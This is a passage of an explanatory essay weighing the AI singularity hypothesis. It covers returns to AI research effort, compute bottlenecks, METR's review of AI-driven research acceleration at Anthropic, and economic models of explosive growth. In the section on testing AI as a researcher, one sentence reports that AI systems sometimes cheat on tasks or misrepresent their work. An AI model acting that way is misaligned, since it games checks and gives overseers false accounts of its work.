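Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad criticized a weak claim that people had been making online, in which AI improves without accelerating and only reaches human-level general intelligence. He called this an entirely different claim and accused its supporters of retreating from what they had said.

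He is right about the history, since Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all meant something more dramatic. But the newer claim could still be true. Steady progress to human-level AI would matter a great deal to anyone whose job the AI could do, but it would not show that Good's conclusion is right.

A reader of the summary also asked Thorstad why the growth had to be "sustained" when a few days of explosion might be enough. He answered that growth which accelerates only briefly ends up like world population between 1800 and 2000, impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings and no longer control their own fate, however fast growth is afterwards. The reader was defending Vinge's event horizon, which a single machine could bring about, whereas Thorstad was attacking Good's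 explosion, which needs a long series of machines.

Another reply to Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is that if economic growth has been hyperbolic for thousands of years, as Roodman's model suggests, continued hyperbolic growth would hardly be extraordinary. The long-run record is too uncertain to give this reply much support, and population no longer drives the acceleration as it once did. Thorstad's demand is reasonable, but it is no guide to what the evidence will be.

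The proportionality thesis is an empirical claim, because the meanings of "intelligent" and "design" don't determine whether a machine that is 10 percent better at research will produce a successor that is 12 percent better, 10 percent or 5. Chalmers appeals to Turing, and Thorstad to drugs, crops and computer chips, but none of these is a case of AI improving AI. Chan and colleagues judge the direct evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, though consistent with an explosion. That evidence also comes from only the first few generations of AI systems that have helped to build their successors, while Chalmers's argument needs 49 generations if each is 10 percent better than the last.

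## Whether AI research speeds up or runs into diminishing returns

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each new idea is harder to find than the last. Whether that slows AI progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly machines can add researchers. Economists had measured this growing difficulty in other fields before anyone tried to measure it in AI.

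In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the research done in a field with the progress it produced. Their best-known example is Moore's law, where the research needed for each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, the figure Thorstad uses. The American economy shows a similar pattern. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* summarises their finding that the number of researchers grew to 23 times its 1930 level while economic growth stayed flat or fell.

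The economist Teresa Fort and her coauthors disagree. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they studied more than four decades of data on American firms and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and turn those ideas into growth about as well. It is therefore unclear why the whole economy has not sped up. But the study relies partly on patents, which can cover tiny or huge improvements. For AI that improves AI, the size of each improvement matters more than the number of ideas, so the figures for chips are a better guide.

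### The research equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)E^λ

In this model, the growth rate of AI software quality is cE^λ/A^β, where A is software quality, E is research effort, and c is a constant. Software includes algorithms and training data as well as code. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much more a larger group of researchers achieves in the same time. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, and each doubling of effort multiplies it by 2^λ. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, software that doubles in quality in one year needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after.

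While people do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI systems did all of it, E would depend on A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation, and calling the combined constant C, gives

dA/dt = CA^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law from the earlier mathematics, with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1.

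Suppose β is 1, so r equals λ, and the first doubling after full automation takes a year. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, while if r is 1.4, each takes 76 percent as long.

| Doublings of software quality | Years if r = 0.7 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 5 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 30.3 | 10 | 3.87 |
| 20 | 273 | 20 | 4.11 |
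| Infinitely many | never | never | 4.13 |

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference λ − β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r would still be 1.4, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings would take 7.7 years.

When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times the technology doubles divided by the number of times effort doubles. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, so r was about 5. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its returns were far above the dividing line. If chips had done their own research, transistor counts would have grown faster and faster.

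For the whole economy, r looks much lower. A 23-fold increase in researchers is about 4.5 doublings. If productivity grew by 2 percent a year over the same eighty-odd years, it doubled about 2.4 times, so r is roughly ½.

Chan and colleagues warn against applying the chip figure to AI. Bloom and his coauthors counted research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Better AI software would multiply the researchers but not the equipment, so the relevant r is lower.

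### Estimates of r for AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from the available data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9.

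The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below and above 1, so progress in either field might accelerate or fade.

Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. They round up to nine doublings and calculate that these would take 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

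If nothing limited the growth, all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit into the next two months. (Li and colleagues' date was slightly earlier because they used 4.5 months as the doubling time at the first instant, and Chan and colleagues used it as the length of the whole first doubling.)

The λ value of 1.40 seems too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, although some of them would surely duplicate one another's work. The data probably cannot separate λ from β very well. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

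Other problems affect r itself. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help a great deal in large training runs and little in small ones. Some of the gains counted as software progress may therefore have depended on bigger computers, in which case r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

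Some omissions would instead make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as a larger number of AI researchers, though a thousand mediocre scientists may not be able to do what one brilliant scientist can.

Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold in a year or two. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems with expert ability cost no more to run than today's. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon, but some problems have to be solved one after another, and experiments take time.

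### Computers for the experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and software improvements do not create more computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computers.

Whether AI research speeds up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, researchers can compensate for scarce computers by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and the condition for acceleration is still r above 1. If it is below 1, the computers limit useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas were getting easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider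 this scenario fairly implausible.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, more researchers always help, but they help less when computing power is fixed. If computing power and researchers contribute equally to research, fixing computing power halves the effect of λ. Ho and Whitfill's average then falls from 1.40 to 0.70, and r falls from about 1.4 to 0.7. In the table above, ten doublings would take thirty years instead of under four.

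Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and computers seemed easy to substitute for each other.

They then changed the model to use the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. These models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The elasticity came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

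The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the share of computing power used for research at only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

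More efficient algorithms would not remove a shortage of large experiments, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion. Smaller experiments could help. If researchers could predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large, they could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-time gain, and to keep the loop going, AI systems would have to keep getting better at such predictions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but it is unclear how far this can go.

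### Long training runs and stubborn tasks

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks by the seventeenth month, so it would have to double six times during a single three-month run. Ord showed that if each new generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce, growth can be very fast but cannot reach a mathematical singularity.

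Companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. More efficient algorithms would also let them reach a given level of ability with a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either would help.

They also expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn partly from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research shares some of this advantage, because an AI can change a program and measure the result at once. Biology offers far fewer quick checks, so an explosion in AI research might not help other sciences much.

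Some research tasks may be hard to automate and become the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model of both software and hardware by Tom Davidson and three economists. In that model, automation can still produce an explosion if it advances quickly enough and the share of hard-to-automate tasks keeps shrinking. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks would stay hard to automate.

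### The arguments against an explosion

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Noahpinion reports that they estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That doesn't settle whether research will accelerate, because ideas in chips became eighteen times harder to find while r stayed at about 5. An argument against acceleration needs evidence that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.

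The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI progress to stay very fast compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have.

Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little AI can do alone. OpenAI measured how often its models finished real research tasks without help. They succeeded 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, and could manage 80 percent only on tasks of up to about fifteen minutes. On coding benchmarks, models at that time reached 80 percent on tasks lasting hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to make benchmark scores a poor guide to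 research ability.

These figures describe how much research AI had automated by July 2026, whereas r describes what would happen after full automation. The share was also changing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 percent in March. Naam points out that Anthropic classified no tasks as completed by AI entirely on its own, so a person was still directing even that 26 percent.

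Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that running more agents in parallel lets them solve many problems faster, but that the gains diminish quickly on harder problems. If so, λ is much lower than Ho and Whitfill's 1.40, and millions of AI researchers would achieve far less than their number suggests. But solving many separate problems quickly is still useful, since much of AI research consists of testing many small changes.

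The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress at AI research as it has at mathematics. He argues that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that in both a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. An automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do about fifty times as much work in a week. The comparison is weakest where checking is slow or expensive, as with ideas that can be tested only in a very large training run.

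### METR's study of Anthropic

Evidence from inside a leading AI company came out in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research at the company's invitation. Its staff had data on unreleased models, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

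METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks.

| Way of estimating | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
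| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's older scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

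METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the index estimate of 1.9 times the old rate is right, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

METR had no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

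Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

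Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which might tempt a company to exaggerate its progress. But METR judged that Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

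### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much software progress must speed up to double overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's capabilities depend on both software and the computing power used in training. Suppose software used to contribute two units of progress a year and computing power one. To double the total from three to six while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, software must speed up threefold.

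Better software depends on computers for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software progress. Cotra allows for software progress becoming two to three times as fast, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast.

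Anthropic's employees gave a similar number. Those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gains do not simply carry over to a company.

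An earlier METR experiment gives another reason for doubt. In the 2025 study, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks took about 19 percent longer with it. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Code counts are more objective, but they can also mislead. Anthropic engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

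### Tests of AI as a researcher

Chan and colleagues collect other, mixed evidence on how well AI does research. AI systems working without people have found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. In some situations, they are also better than people at predicting which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking.

Choosing experiments better would ease the computing bottleneck. A laboratory that used AI to learn twice as much from each experiment would be in much the same position as one with twice as many computers. If the gain kept growing and also applied to experiments near the size of the largest models, the loop could avoid the limit in Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic model.

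One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot solve some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and people then have to intervene.

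These findings fit METR's fairly well. METR learned from interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A machine that picks experiments well and writes code quickly can help researchers a great deal if they choose the direction and catch its mistakes, but it is not yet reliable enough to keep a research loop going without them.

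In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to thezvi, METR's study led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, a commentator quoted in the same article, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues get a later date from METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could do tasks that take experts several months. All these forecasts assume that recent trends will continue, which diminishing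 returns could prevent.

### Telling a boost from a loop

A doubling of the rate of progress could be a one-time boost, like the gain from giving every researcher a better computer. Suppose software quality has been doubling every 4.5 months, β is 1, and a new tool suddenly doubles the rate of progress but never improves. The difficulty of finding new ideas then rises twice as fast as before, while research effort still grows at its old rate, so progress slows to 1.33 times its old rate after 4.5 months and about 1.09 times after a year.

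A single boost therefore does not easily explain a gain that has lasted for a year, unless ideas in AI get harder to find much more slowly than Ho and Whitfill's average suggests. If β were only 0.2, as the chip figures imply, progress would still be about 1.5 times as fast a year after a single boost, which is within the range of METR's estimates but below the central one. Cotra's explanation, that the help from AI has kept growing, is more likely.

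Growing help from AI does not show that r is above 1 either, because AI could be taking over a larger share of the work, and that share cannot rise above 100 percent. If two companies automated their research at the same pace, one with an r of 0.7 and the other with an r of 1.4, both would see progress accelerate while machines replaced people. The first company's doublings would start to take longer only after machines were doing everything, while the second's would keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues think that AI's contribution has not yet reached the point where progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

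The same companies could estimate r from their own records before AI research is fully automated. If they waited until then, a company with an r of 1.4 would have little time left before progress became extremely fast. To make the estimate, they would need to know how research spending divides among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much computing power it takes to train and run a model of fixed ability. If research effort doubled twice while computing power stayed the same, and software quality doubled three times, r would be about 1.5. If quality doubled only once, r would be about 0.5.

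Companies rarely hold their computing power constant, so they would have to separate its effect from that of extra researchers. They could randomly give comparable teams different amounts of computing power and compare the results. If teams with plenty of AI researchers but little computing power kept up with the others, the computing bottleneck would look weak. If they stalled, r would probably be below 1 for a company that could not buy more chips.

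METR saw many of the necessary records at Anthropic, including its history of algorithmic efficiency and its spending on AI agents, but could not publish the details. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report such figures to regulators and outside auditors. An auditor could then estimate r without giving competitors the road map that McCandlish worries about.

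## Whether faster invention would bring explosive economic growth

A company could find that r, its returns to research effort, was well above 1 while the rest of the economy hardly changed. An economic singularity is larger: the growth rate of total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), keeps rising. The machines in the island's sealed building had an intelligence explosion without an economic singularity. GDP includes haircuts, nursing and bridges as well as software, and fast progress in one of these does not automatically speed up the others.

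Economists argue more often about explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, defines this as growth about ten times faster than today's. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Jones (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economic future. Explosive growth would therefore mean about 20 percent a year, with output doubling in less than four years. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years without changing the rate much.

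### Weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained how very fast progress in some industries can do little to speed up growth in the economy as a whole. Factories make far more goods per worker than they did in Beethoven's day, but a string quartet still takes four players just as long to perform. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay roughly in line with factory wages to keep them, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. If people keep wanting concerts, nursing and teaching, a growing share of spending and workers goes to activities that improve slowly, and the economy's growth rate moves towards the slow rate at which those activities improve.

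Jones applies the same idea to tasks, comparing the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they have taken over, but the tasks people still do limit everything that depends on them.

Suppose a town builds houses, and each house takes 1,000 hours of design and paperwork and 1,000 hours of construction. Software then makes the design and paperwork 1,000 times more productive, so a house takes 1,001 hours of work instead of 2,000. The town can build 1.998 times as many houses as before if the clerks and designers learn to build, but no more than before if they don't. Even if design and paperwork took no time, the town could only double the number of houses it builds.

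The town is an extreme case because no amount of extra paperwork can replace a wall. In most of the economy, buyers can shift some of their spending towards whatever has become cheap. The elasticity of substitution, which earlier measured how easily researchers could replace computers, here measures how easily the output of fast-improving tasks can replace that of slow-improving ones. In the table, half of all work becomes 1,000 times more productive and workers can move freely between tasks.

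| Elasticity of substitution | Total output compared with before | Limit if the improved tasks became free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 1.25 | 120 times | none |
| 2 | 500 times | none |

The same invention could double output or multiply it by hundreds, depending on a number that economists have mostly estimated from price changes much smaller than the invention would cause.

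The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) uses similar arithmetic against the optimists. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would add only 20 percent to output, or about 11 percent under strict complementarity. But an extra 20 percent over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the present rate. The estimate also assumes that AI will do little for construction, care and hospitality, which may not be true once robots improve.

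The limit that weak links place on output rises as machines take over more of the tasks. If machines do their share almost for free and the tasks are strict complements, output per worker is one divided by the share of the original work that people still do. When people do half of it, output is twice the starting level, and when they do a hundredth, it is a hundred times that level. For output per worker to grow by 15 percent a year, the human share would have to halve about every five years, compared with every 35 years for 2 percent growth. So the speed of automation matters at least as much as whether bottlenecks exist.

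Jones expects the bottlenecks to slow AI's effects for decades but not prevent them. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated nearly every weak link. (Anthropic approached him about a job after he had finished the article, and he has worked there since the end of June, on leave from Stanford.) Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation raises output by 4 percent by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks such estimates differ from those of AI researchers mainly because economists regard weak links as serious constraints.

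*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which labour eventually stops limiting growth. At any fixed level of automation, labour and capital may be complements. But as the economy accumulates data and capital, machines can do more tasks, until labour hardly matters and output becomes infinite in finite time. An economist who measured the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital early on would find a value below 1 and might wrongly rule out explosive growth.

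### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) searched economic statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion. He identified the key question as how easily information can be substituted for conventional inputs. Robin Hanson quotes the main simulation in his Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*. In the simulation, the amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25.

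Because that elasticity is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with information capital, and capital's share of income rises. Eventually output depends almost entirely on capital. Since people can reinvest output in more capital, and each year's capital is 10 percent more productive than the last, the growth rate rises even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

The model implies six trends that statisticians could look for as the singularity approaches. Hanson reports that four of the six failed because the best estimates went in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down when it should have been speeding up. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* adds that capital's share of income should approach 100 percent, but workers in the United States still receive about 60 percent. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the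 post interprets as not before 2100.

This was good evidence that an explosion had not begun, but Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The tests also have little power to detect the early stages. In his model, the acceleration starts slowly because capital at first earns a modest share of income, so an economy on its way to a singularity could look ordinary for many years. Both trends are easy to check again each year. A jump in capital's share would be especially informative, because a brief economic boom can raise productivity growth without changing who earns the income.

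### Research sectors that help one another

In Nordhaus's main simulation, technology improves at a fixed pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models an economy that helps to produce the technology. The model divides research into a network of sectors. For example, better chips make software research more productive, and better software helps people design chips.

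Two kinds of feedback offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Technological feedback occurs when progress and automation in one sector help researchers in the others. Economic feedback occurs when new technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if together they outweigh diminishing returns.

Sectors that would slow down alone can accelerate together. As an invented example, suppose that each time software doubles in quality, AI researchers running on it can produce 0.6 of another doubling. Better chips contribute another 0.3, and research funded by higher output contributes 0.2. The total is 1.1, so software progress speeds up as long as hardware keeps pace. For hardware, suppose the equivalent contributions are 0.4 from its own progress, 0.4 from software and 0.3 from higher output, which also add up to 1.1. Growth is then explosive,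 although neither sector has an r above 1 by itself. Without the contribution from higher output, the totals would be 0.9 and 0.8, and both sectors would slow down.

Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with 5 percent automation in the other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Scarce computers, which worried Whitfill and Wu, seem less of a problem here, since the economy can build more computers and improve them while the software advances.

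The result assumes full automation of software research, so it does not predict when that automation will happen. At the end of October 2026, METR still found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. The calibration also relies on highly uncertain estimates of r. And the explosion can occur despite bottlenecks only if machines take over tasks quickly enough. If the last few tasks could not be automated for twenty years, the economy would behave more like Jones's.

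The six-year figure also depends on how quickly money and improvements move through the network. Investors have to put the extra output into research, and chip factories can take years to build. If one essential stage of the loop has a minimum duration, Ord's theorem rules out literally infinite growth. The date would then mark roughly when growth became extremely fast, and construction delays could push it back.

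Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, had reviewed the wider literature with Philip Trammell. They found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This is compatible with the simulation's result, because the simulation includes some automation outside software and a link from output back to research. A software explosion confined to the laboratories would have neither feature.

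### Twenty percent or five

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth. First, doubling the number of workers and machines would double output, and if the workers were AI, the extra researchers would also improve technology, so output could more than double. This would restore the loop that Kremer described, except that factories would produce the new workers. Second, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. Third, rapid automation could bring a large one-time gain in a short period. They also examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judge most of these unlikely to be decisive and consider explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they think high confidence is unwarranted.

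In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Both were discussing AI able to do most of the thinking that people now do for pay, so much of their disagreement was about how such AI would affect the economy.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas make the most detailed recent case for slower growth, although they think the explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about levels of income. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as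 rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on people's intuitions about how rich a society can become. Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years makes people about 19 times as rich, which few Americans in 1876 would have believed.

Moll and Imas's better argument concerns what an explosion requires. They show that even a textbook growth model can produce one, because replacing labour with capital removes labour as a bottleneck. In practice, they argue, several things would all have to be true:

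- Automation would have to be fast and spread across the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Someone would have to buy the output, and firms would have to invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the economy's value largely intact.
- AI would have to automate research and so make technology itself improve explosively.

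The condition about spending is Baumol's argument again. Statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose a tenth of spending goes to automated goods whose output grows by 50 percent a year, and the rest goes to care, land and live performance, which grow by 1 percent. The whole economy then grows by 5.9 percent. As the automated goods get cheaper, their share of spending may fall, which would slow growth. Explosive growth therefore requires that people buy enormous quantities of the cheap goods or that machines learn the remaining work. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* reports a related objection from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, that Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's benefits leaves out anything new that AI might do.

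The condition about buyers is easier to meet than it looks, because machines could spend a long time making power stations, mines and more machines, and this investment counts as output even if households buy none of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy concentrated on reproducing its own equipment could double in about a year, without any better technology.

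Reaching rapid growth would take longer, because today's economy has relatively few factories that make capital goods. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* holds household consumption steady and finds that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation but could within about four, an average of 19 percent a year. These are physical limits, so they leave out planning disputes, wars and owners who would rather not reinvest everything. They suggest that full automation would matter more than any shortage of equipment.

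Explosive growth may not require full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model in which annual growth exceeds 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated. If tasks are strict complements, free machines doing 30 percent of the work would raise output by at most 43 percent. That gain is about 20 percent a year if it arrives over two years, but less than 2 percent a year over twenty.

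Moll has bet money on the slower forecast. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win if American output per person never rises by 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if it does. The rise is measured from the highest earlier level, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count, and only humans count toward the population. The slow-growth side stakes $240,000 against $60,000, so it would break even on average if explosive growth had a 20 percent chance. Moll would win even if output per person grew 8 percent every year until 2033, which would be astonishing for a rich country.

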